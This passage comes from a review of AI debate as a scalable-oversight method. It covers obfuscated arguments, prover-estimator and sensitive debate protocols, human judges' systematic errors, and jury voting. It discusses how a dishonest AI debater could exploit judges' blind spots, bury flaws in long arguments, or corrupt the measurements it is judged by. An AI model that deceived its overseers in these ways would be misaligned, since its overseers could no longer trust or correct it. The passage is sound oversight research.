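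They make an exception for parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed, but this exception seems to require that the parties can present all their evidence and that the judge can take it in. The debaters in the lamp example have completely opposed interests, and the judge still reaches the wrong answer because the honest debater runs out of turns. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, an additional party can leave the person deciding worse off, because each party may disclose less when it expects others to disclose more.

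To learn from silence, a judge has to know what the parties could have said. A buyer who has never heard of timing belts won't notice that the seller didn't mention when the belt was last replaced.

### When the AIs must learn what convinces the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people will probably lie less in computation than in facts about the universe that it has learned and people haven't. They rely on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which Brown-Cohen and Irving used to argue that people could reproduce an AI's reasoning in their own way. Lechner and colleagues instead conclude from it that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does, it has probably learned something about which cases occur in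 nature.

This explains AlphaFold well, but it doesn't show that computation matters little. An AI that can carry out a 10,000-step literature review in a minute has a large computational advantage over a person, even though no step is hard in this sense.

Despite this motivation, their formal model represents debaters who don't know what will convince the judge, not a judge who lacks facts. In each round, the debaters receive a new yes-or-no question. The Proposer argues for an answer, the Responder argues against that answer, and the judge gives a verdict according to a fixed rule. The debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using, and they see the verdicts but never the true answers. The true answer is defined as the one that a Proposer arguing perfectly could defend before this judge against any reply. The model therefore measures how quickly AIs learn what the judge's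 standards imply.

Lechner and colleagues give an example in which opposed debaters can keep making mistakes even though the judge follows the rule perfectly. The judge's verdict on one special question is always correct, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, all with the answer no. To defend "no" on an ordinary question, the Proposer must choose between two arguments, only one of which will survive the Responder's objection. The Proposer cannot tell which, so it loses half of these debates despite giving the right answer.

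So over T rounds, no Proposer can guarantee fewer than T/2 expected losses. A Proposer that guesses at random every time the special question comes up also meets this standard, so it counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, this Proposer will be wrong about half the time. Two AIs that cooperated to find the truth would make at most one mistake, because the first verdict would tell them the answer.

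Lechner and colleagues present this as a case where cooperating debaters succeed and opposed ones fail, but it shows only that opposed debaters can fail. An opposed Proposer could also remember the first verdict, and it would lose fewer debates if it did. The standard of worst-case performance permits the failure but doesn't cause it. Cooperation also requires both AIs to aim for the right answer, and having them argue against each other was meant to avoid relying on that.

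Their other main result concerns wrong verdicts. Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes for the best cooperating debaters when every verdict is right. If up to k verdicts are wrong, then on some problems the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. By contrast, a learner who is shown the answers directly, with k of them false, makes about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly.

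The proof uses a problem with 40 possible arguments, where either exactly one proves that the answer is yes, or none does and the answer is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round. If the judge is reliable, they can try all 40 in 20 rounds, alternating between yes and no in the meantime, and make ten mistakes. But if the judge might wrongly dismiss the decisive argument the first 100 times, they have to keep going back to all 40. Over 4,000 rounds, a judge who is wrong at most 100 times (2.5%) can cause the debaters to make about 1,000 mistakes (25%) on average.

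The calculation assumes that the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most damage. This may be plausible for a judge with a knowledge gap, whose errors would cluster on the questions that require the missing knowledge. Such a judge would also keep making these errors, so k would grow with the number of questions and the limit of 16kd would offer little protection.

### Evidence that the judge can recognise

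In all of these results, the judge can recognise decisive evidence once it is available. The judge can read a biopsy result, run an experiment on a protein or see that a switch is off. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the judge's recognition of a winning argument defines the right answer. The ability to recognise such evidence separates an information gap from the other knowledge gaps. The results therefore extend the guarantees beyond judges who lack only time, as long as the judge has enough samples or the debaters have enough turns.

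The condition does not hold when the judge lacks a relevant concept. A laboratory report may confirm that a tumour is HER2-positive, but a judge who doesn't know the term cannot tell which treatment this supports. In a feature debate, this judge could check the feature's value but wouldn't know how to update on it. Revealing something else could help only if it explained the term, and Kovařík and Carey's debaters can reveal only feature values.

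Kovařík and Carey's model assumes away the difficulty of a tacit gap by including the missing knowledge in the judge's starting probabilities. Suppose the features are the brightness of each point in a mammogram, and the question is whether the patient has cancer. An untrained judge can verify any of these numbers. The judge in the model isn't shown the image, but already knows how likely cancer is for every possible combination of the numbers, which is more than any radiologist knows.

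PAC verification is a partial exception. An untrained judge with enough biopsy results can verify that a network misdiagnoses at most 5% of patients like these, without learning to read a mammogram. However, this bound is an average, so the judge still can't tell whether the network is wrong about the patch in front of them. The method also requires labels that don't depend on the skill the judge lacks. There is no equivalent of a biopsy for whether a contract is fair, so those labels would have to come from someone's judgment. If the judge supplies them, the test won't catch errors that the network shares with the judge.

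## Arguments too long to check and knowledge learned from examples

To assess a single diagnosis rather than a network's average error rate, a judge needs reasons, but an AI that learned from examples may have none it can state in a debate.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, such as a calculation or a proof, and the other is generalising from data, as a radiologist does when recognising a tumour in a mammogram after seeing thousands of others. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, so it can check something an AI learned from data only if there is also a step-by-step argument for it. That argument may be quite unlike the way the AI reached its answer.

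Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that such arguments exist for a substantial share of what an AI knows. If Lechner and colleagues are right that an AI's advantage will lie mainly in what it has learned about the world, the value of debate depends heavily on the size of that share. It also depends on whether an honest AI can defend the arguments once it has found them.

### How a short argument becomes a long one

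Suppose two beads slide without friction down wires of different shapes, starting from rest at the same height and finishing at the same lower height. A physicist knows that they arrive at the same speed because energy is conserved. A judge who has never learned about energy could add up the effect of gravity along each wire, piece by piece. If the judge divides each wire into 1,000 pieces, the physicist's one-line argument becomes a 2,000-step calculation.

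Explaining the conservation of energy might not be enough, because the physicist's trust in it comes partly from experience, which they can't state as a premise.

An argument grows quickly when its concepts rest on other concepts. If an expert's argument has ten steps, and each takes ten simpler steps to justify, the judge needs 100 steps to follow it. If those steps must be broken down the same way twice more, the judge needs 10,000.

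The long version is also unfamiliar to the expert, who never used it to reach the answer and so may be no better than anyone else at spotting a mistake deep inside it. *Debate update* points out that even an honest debater may have to present an argument that doesn't match their own reasoning, because they must either justify their instincts or do without them. So the judge can't reject an argument just because the debater reached the conclusion another way.

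### A flaw that neither debater can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw. The simplest example in *Debate update* concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes.

A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For every prime p except 2, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. Practical tests refine this idea. Finding the factors of a large number is far harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

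Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob has run a test and knows that she is wrong. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits the range up to the square root in half and claims that neither half contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but to tell which, Bob would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. If they keep halving the range, Bob has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row. The debate about counting primes had the same structure, but there Bob could work out which half was wrong.

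Bob can offer an argument too, a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, although she doesn't know where, and Bob has to say the same about her argument. If the judge checks a few steps of each, the steps checked in Bob's argument will all be correct, and the steps checked in Alice's will almost always all be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be easy to find, so that Alice's failure to find one is evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried about arguments that give the judge no sign of whether a mistake would be easy to find.

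Length alone can make an argument hard to verify. Suppose an argument has 300 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A judge who is 99% sure of each step, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 5% sure of the conclusion, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. To be 95% sure of it, the judge would have to be about 99.98% sure of each step. Spot checks don't help much. If exactly one step is false, checking ten steps at random will find it about 3% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as they would if the argument were sound.

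The experiments used physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track, a ball on a string and the like. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. Each had answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks, such as making a vague statement and later claiming that it meant whatever was convenient. For AIs, their remedy for this trick is *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so one substitute for human debaters was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

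These changes did not prevent obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they studied allowed a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. In an honest argument about icebergs, the debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim. To repair it, the debater would have had to go back and discuss gravity and the iceberg's buoyancy in both water and air.

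This evidence is a set of worked examples rather than measured error rates, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It does show that the difficulty arises in ordinary language as well as in number theory. One comment under the report explains why an honest expert may struggle to discredit such an argument. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that a particular approach will get messy, but that feeling is also knowledge learned from examples, so the expert has the same difficulty defending it.

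Barnes and Christiano restated the consequence in terms of complexity classes. With cross-examination, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle even some problems outside PSPACE. When debaters are limited to polynomial time, they concluded, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class like NP except that the judge may also use random choices. In practice, this means claims whose whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write down in steps the judge understands.

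### "I don't know" answers in recursive debate

The model with two oracles, H for human judgment and D for the AI's learned heuristics, shows how the same problem arises in recursive debate. In the example of a 1,000-step plan, Alice writes down one of D's answers at each step, and Bob names an answer he thinks is false. The debate then covers only the steps behind that answer.

Now suppose D replies "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions. Alice can still answer "yes" or "no" to each. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, Bob can't do better than pick one at random, so he will find the wrong one in about one debate out of 1,000. He could instead go through the 1,000 steps behind every answer, but that would take a million steps, which recursion was supposed to avoid.

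Doubly efficient debate (2023) avoids this problem because Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge, and Bob can carry out the same steps himself. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that keeps recursion but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then show that his estimates are wrong.

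*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules in full. In outline, they are:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting payment, which is larger on average if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
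3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A simple agreed rule converts these probabilities into a probability for the original claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. In the last round, H judges the claim directly, and Alice and Bob are scored on how Bob's estimate compares with H's answer.

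Suppose Alice truthfully says that caffeine improves learning, and Bob dishonestly puts the probability at 50%. Alice says this is too low, cites three trials, and argues that caffeine improves learning if at least two of them are sound. If Bob gives each trial a 90% chance of being sound and treats them as independent, his estimates imply that Alice's claim is 97% likely. This is 47 percentage points above his earlier figure, so Alice gains.

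Bob could stay consistent by giving each trial a probability of only 50%. Alice would then pick a trial and break it down further, and eventually H would confirm some detail to which Bob had given only 50%. Because the stakes rise each round, this loss outweighs anything he gained earlier.

Now suppose Alice is lying. Her claim depends on all ten subclaims she offers, exactly one of which is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which fits his view that her claim is wrong. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 times the stake. One time in ten, it is false and she loses 0.9 times the stake. On average she gains nothing, whether she says 90% is too low or too high, so Bob can protect himself without finding the false subclaim.

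Code reviewers do something similar. They often can't point to a bug, but they can say that a function looks risky and ask for tests. A programmer whose code is full of hidden bugs, and who doesn't know where they are, can't show that the reviewer is too pessimistic about any particular part.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats soundness and completeness separately. For soundness, it shows that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff to at most

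(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims, and η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by using more computation. If Alice always gives the wrong answer, she therefore earns at most η, however confusing her arguments are.

The completeness guarantee is that an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob, but only if she can break the question down in a way that isn't too sensitive to small errors and can answer every subclaim correctly. If these conditions hold for almost all questions, and training reaches the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly. If her average payoff stays below the expected level, the developers know that training has not succeeded.

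The soundness guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still benefit from lying about some of them. The bound on Bob's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, q, because it includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure, so developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find a strategy that works as well.

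### Stable arguments

The condition on sensitivity is called stability. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of error in the conclusion is at most ρ times ε. The paper adopted this definition in a July 2026 revision, after its authors found an error in the original main theorem.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, which makes it easy for Bob to spread a lie across them. He can say that a true claim is only 50% likely and still give each subclaim a probability of about 93%, since 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. If each subclaim depends on ten more, he can give those about 99.3%. A few levels down, his estimates are so close to the truth that he loses almost nothing when H confirms a subclaim.

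A majority vote is harder to exploit. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and 200 out of 300 do. At least 50 of the 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In general, if a share s of a large number of studies is in favour, ρ is s / (s − ½).

The number of debates that developers must run before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels, so a smaller ρ saves a lot of work. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, the full tree has a million leaf questions. Developers would need roughly 64 debates if ρ is 2, but roughly a million if every subclaim is needed (ρ = 10), in which case the protocol saves nothing.

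Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by finding independent evidence. If three pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. John von Neumann used the same principle to show how unreliable parts can produce reliable results. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that an argument always has a stable version if there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of it. The 2026 revision still describes the idea but no longer includes the theorem.

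But the three pieces of evidence have to be independent. If they tend to be wrong together, the majority could be wrong up to 15% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. Three studies might all use the same faulty test, for example. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so someone has to establish it another way. A judge who wrongly accepts the three studies as independent may reward a false conclusion, so getting stability by voting puts soundness at risk as well as completeness. An untrained judge may struggle to tell whether two pieces of evidence share a source of error.

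Training an AI to recognise tumours from a million images leaves it with a set of weights, and it may have no record of what any one image contributed. Even if it could produce the images, each might support its conclusion only slightly. If 51% of the relevant images favour "tumour", ρ is 51. And if most of them came from one hospital's scanner, they could all be misleading in the same way. So learning from many examples can give the AI an excellent reason to be confident without giving it a stable argument to present.

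### Translation without a bilingual speaker

Christiano's post *unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) describes a case that combines these difficulties. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language. None of the Klingon text comes with a translation, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it should be able to translate. But a human who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two translations is better.

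Suppose one debater says the word "qapla" means "great success", and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is only weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh many of them. To interpret any one sentence, the judge also has to know what its other words mean, which may be just as hard to settle as the meaning of "qapla". In that case, the argument doesn't form a tree that ends in simple questions, because the claims depend on one another for support.

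The honest debater may also know the answer but be unable to find the sentences that support it. Christiano compares this debater to a person who can translate between Spanish and English but doesn't remember all the documents that taught them what a word means.

The example may be less bad than it looks. A debater who lies about one word may have to reinterpret many others to stay consistent, and might soon run into a contradiction. A commenter on the post suggested having each debater write a whole dictionary, after which the judge would pick a random passage and decide which dictionary helped more. Someone replied that running such debates throughout training would probably take too many resources, and that dictionaries leave out most of what people know about a language. Christiano hoped to use a method called learning the prior, which would train a second model to explain what phrases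 mean, but he described it as vague.

Hiring better judges would help only for a while. Most of what language models knew in 2020 had come from some human, so developers could in principle have found a person who knew it. Christiano expected later models to produce knowledge that no human has.

### Barnes's objection and the replies

Barnes commented on the new protocol under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She thought that the paper should not substantially change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original report.

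She said she had always seen this as a problem of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting Bob's proof that the primality test works while rejecting Alice's argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. Every step of Bob's proof has to be right, so the proof isn't stable, and the new protocol doesn't guarantee him a reward for it.

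Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why she didn't see the result as more significant. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, but that most people who worried about them had not. He agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments are available, and proposed a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem and debate whether it uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about what a textbook author would find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

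Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, though she considered translation a clear counterexample. The second was a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. Mathematicians can quickly see whether a step in the proof about the primality test is correct, but they can't see which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that detected this difference could accept long, unstable arguments from debaters who understood them. It still would not cover knowledge for which there is no argument people can understand.

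Irving agreed with her. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, which is why few researchers had studied it in detail. When another commenter asked which claims lack stable arguments, he listed three requirements: the argument must be stable, it must be compact, and Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim. Without the last requirement, Alice could turn almost any question into algebra, much as the proof of the single-prover theorem does. She would then always have plenty of independent evidence in theory, but might not know how to work any of it out.

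The protocol also requires the two debaters to know roughly the same things as each other, though the judge may know much less than they do. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob should also be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Irving said the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition.

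### Sensitive debate

A protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 relaxes this last condition. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she also has to say whether each is true. Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. He first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and if this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there. At the end, H judges one simple claim.

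If Alice's conclusion is false, her subclaims must contain enough errors to change it, so each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. Over d levels, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. The following table applies this to an argument with 300 subclaims at each level.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Minimum chance that one pick finds an error | Debates needed on average to catch a lie, with three levels |
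|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 subclaims | 300 | 0.3% | Up to 27 million |
| A majority, with 51% in favour | 51 | 2% | Up to about 133,000 |
| A majority, with two thirds in favour | 4 | 25% | Up to 64 |
| A majority, with 90% in favour | 2.25 | 44% | Up to about 11 |

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which of them are true, so Alice gains nothing by knowing where the flaw is. The guarantee also holds for every question instead of on average, if they repeat the debate often enough. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

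Alice still has to find a stable argument and solve every subclaim in it. Li and colleagues state that their protocol handles exactly the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it doesn't help the translator who can't cite the right sentences.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the leaf questions are all different, checking the argument reliably takes on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> queries to H. This count includes Bob's predictions of H's answers and the questions the judge asks a person. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and can see the entire tree. But the result depends on treating human judgment as a black box, and they conclude that further progress will require relaxing that assumption.

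*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends the restriction to stable arguments much as Chen and colleagues defended robustness, arguing that people should distrust a conclusion based on fuzzy human judgments if one wrong judgment would overturn it. This seems right for social science but not for mathematics, where a good proof often needs every line. The paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would work for Bob's proof about the primality test, but it would not help a radiologist or a translator.

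### Keeping soundness and losing completeness

Suppose an honest AI has learned to recognise a tumour, but the judge has never studied a mammogram. Even if some argument could lead this judge to the right answer, the AI may be unable to find it, or the argument may be too sensitive to small errors. Completeness then fails, because the AI can be right but unable to win. Soundness doesn't require the AI to have a good argument. If the AI supports a false claim with an argument that nobody can follow, Bob can assign low probabilities to the subclaims or, in the newer protocol, object that the argument is too sensitive.

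However, soundness is relative to H, because both theorems define the correct answer by a tree of claims that ends in questions to H. Alice doesn't have to be able to find this tree, but it has to exist. If no tree connects what the untrained judge can see to whether the patient has cancer, the theorems don't apply to the diagnosis. If the tree exists but the judge answers its leaf questions wrongly, the protocol will enforce the wrong answer.

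Losing completeness is safer than losing soundness, but it can leave the AI with little reason to report what it knows. On questions where the AI has no stable argument, training may give an honest answer no more reward than a dishonest one. *unsupervised translation as a safety problem* describes an AI with an intuition that a certain business plan will make a lot of money. A user who ignores such advice may fall behind competitors who follow it, but following it means the user can check the AI only by its results. Christiano warns that an AI judged purely on measured results tends to corrupt the measurements.

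## What happens when the judge's own answers are wrong

Prover-estimator debate and sensitive debate both assume that H's answers are correct, so neither protects against H's mistakes. The damage from a mistake depends largely on whether the judge notices that they can't answer the question reliably.

### Not knowing and not noticing

Suppose a debate about caffeine comes down to one leaf question. The students who did worst in their first exam drank coffee before the second, and their marks rose. Is this evidence that caffeine helps? The lowest scorers in any exam include people who were just unlucky, so as a group they usually do better next time even without coffee, an effect called regression to the mean. A judge who has never heard of this effect may understand every word of the question and confidently answer yes.

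Another judge with the same concept gap might feel uneasy and say "I don't know". If a claim loses whenever the judge doesn't accept it, this answer weakens only the protocol's completeness, because some true claims will go unrewarded. The confident judge, by contrast, rewards a debater for a false claim. The theorems still hold, since H's "yes" counts as the right answer, but the protocol is unsound when measured against the facts.

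A judge's systematic mistakes do more harm in training than random ones. A judge who errs at random on one question in five still favours the honest debater four times out of five, so training still pushes the AIs towards honesty. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out and worry only about systematic ones. A judge who doesn't know about regression to the mean gives the same wrong answer every time, and the debaters can learn to steer their arguments towards that mistake. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketches an analysis in which debaters exploit the judge's "cognitive blind spots" in this way.

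An honest debater could close the gap by explaining regression to the mean. But the debater has to realise that the judge needs the explanation, and H may answer the leaf question without seeing the rest of the debate. If the judge lacks tacit knowledge, there may be no explanation to give. For example, an untrained judge can look at a faint tumour and feel sure that the tissue is normal.

Buhl and colleagues also describe how a judge can answer every question correctly and still support a false conclusion. This can happen when a debater defines a term differently in two subclaims and the judge sees only the leaf questions.

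### Letting one debater overwrite H

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a protocol that tolerates H's mistakes without anyone knowing where they are. He models H as a probability distribution over answers to each question, because people disagree and change their minds. Asking more people can remove random noise, but if only 30% of them would answer correctly, it makes the wrong answer more certain. The protocol has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error.

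Irving's main assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each question comes up. In the debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob choose a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of the total. Whenever H answers one of these questions in the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

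This protects soundness because Alice wins only if her argument would survive every set of changes that Bob is allowed to make. If the assumption is true, Bob can correct exactly the answers that H gets wrong, so Alice can't win with a false claim by relying on H's mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims that most of 100 caffeine trials are sound. If H would call 70 of them sound, Bob can lower the count to 60 and Alice still wins, but if H would call only 55 sound, Bob can lower it to 45 and she loses. If her claim requires every trial to be sound, Bob can defeat it by changing one answer. Chen and colleagues' single-prover method is similarly restricted to robust computations, but it guards against false reports of H's answers, not against mistakes by H.

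The guarantee applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, because Bob could use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

### Easy questions rarely reach the judge

"At most 1% of questions" could mean the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters put to them. Irving points out that these can be very different.

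Suppose a judge misreads the 1% of patches in ordinary mammograms that contain a certain faint pattern, and reads the rest correctly. The judge would score about 99% on a test of ordinary patches, most of which are plainly normal. But debaters have little reason to argue about plainly normal patches. They argue about doubtful ones, so perhaps 60% of the leaf questions would be about patches with the faint pattern. The same judge would then give the wrong answer in about 60% of debates, which is worse than tossing a coin.

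Debate is meant to narrow a dispute to the point where the two sides disagree, and the judge may be wrong about that point even if both debaters argue in good faith. A dishonest debater also has a reason to steer the dispute toward questions the judge is likely to get wrong.

Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't fully solve the problem. If the developers measure his 1% on ordinary patches, he can overwrite every answer about a faint patch, so Alice can't exploit the judge's mistakes. But he may also overwrite correct answers, which may make an honest Alice lose. If the developers measure the 1% on the leaf questions instead, the rule's assumption is false, because the judge gets 60% of those wrong. Bob may then be unable to correct all the mistakes that Alice relies on.

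Developers can watch the trained debaters to learn which leaf questions come up, but they may not know how often people face each question in ordinary life. Irving notes that the low error rate is an assumption in either case.

A full list of the questions Bob wants to overwrite could also be impossibly long. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, as in cross-examination. The developers make this copy, called Cliff, before the debate begins, and he says whether to overwrite any given question. They reset him after each reply, as in Guan and colleagues' method, and test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overwrite too many. The weakness is that Cliff must have thought out his choices before the debate.

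Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI might put all its remaining errors where human judging fails, and that each error might do as much harm as possible. They argue that the AI would still be safe because it works in an offline data centre that the developers regularly reset, and because it would need many coordinated errors to cause a disaster.

### How many mistakes to allow for

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and AI, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could choose ε. Many of the questions that people would put to H have no known right answers to check H's answers against.

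Irving offered two methods. The first is to have larger teams with more expertise and more time answer some of the questions, and see how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. This works for a knowledge gap only if someone on the team has the missing knowledge. The second is to raise ε until the AI can no longer make progress on the task and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much protection is possible while the AI still makes progress, which may be less than the developers need.

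Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear what level of error would be low enough.

Dai's second objection was that Bob's rule may leave an honest Alice able to win almost no debates. Dai imagined replacing H with an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually halt, which Turing proved no program can determine for every program. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program halts. Bob can overwrite every oracle answer that bears on this program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's possible answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle, even though the oracle is never wrong.

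Dai assumed that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether that was right. It seems to be right in the version with Cliff, since the developers make the copy of Bob after the question is set. Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε.

The objection also applies to ordinary subjects. If people face ten million different questions equally often, 1% is 100,000 questions. The caffeine review uses only 4,000 judgments, so Bob could overwrite all of them. The developers could limit Bob to 40 of the 4,000 by counting only questions about clinical trials of this kind, but they would then have to assume that H is wrong about at most 1% of those questions. That assumption may fail, because a judge who lacks one statistical concept might get 10% of the trial questions wrong while answering more than 99% of questions in general correctly.

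Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are nearly random, but manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction.

### Juries

Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy for systematic errors. This helps when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but combining their votes can amplify a bias they share.

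Independence matters here as it did for Alice's three pieces of evidence. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three lack the same concept and therefore miss the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

| Jurors' errors | One juror | Three jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, all independent | 10% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
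| 10%, of which 6 points come from a shared gap | 10% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 10%, all from a shared gap | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% on most questions, but 60% on a misleading fifth | 16% | 13.5% | 19.6% |

Voting can amplify an error, as the last row shows. On the misleading fifth of questions, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so a large jury is wrong about 98% of the time. Three jurors still do slightly better than one overall, because they make fewer mistakes on the other questions, but 101 jurors do worse than one. If debaters steered most disputes towards the misleading questions, even three jurors would do worse than one.

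Developers could choose jurors with different backgrounds, so that at least one is likely to know about regression to the mean. But in a simple vote, two jurors who don't would outvote that one. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters or to let raters talk before they decide. Weighting by confidence should help when jurors know they are ignorant, but it could make things worse when they don't, because the two mistaken jurors may be very sure of themselves. Discussion seems better suited to a concept gap, since the juror who has the concept can explain it. A radiologist on a jury of novices could not pass on her trained eye by explaining it, so the others would have to trust her judgment.

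In a small experiment, combining AI judges into a jury added little accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct, and tried all ten three-member juries that could be drawn from five of the judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. Three judges of that quality would have reached about 97% if their errors were independent, but the best judges shared most of their mistakes. Choosing jurors whose mistakes differ would have required knowing in advance which questions each would get wrong.

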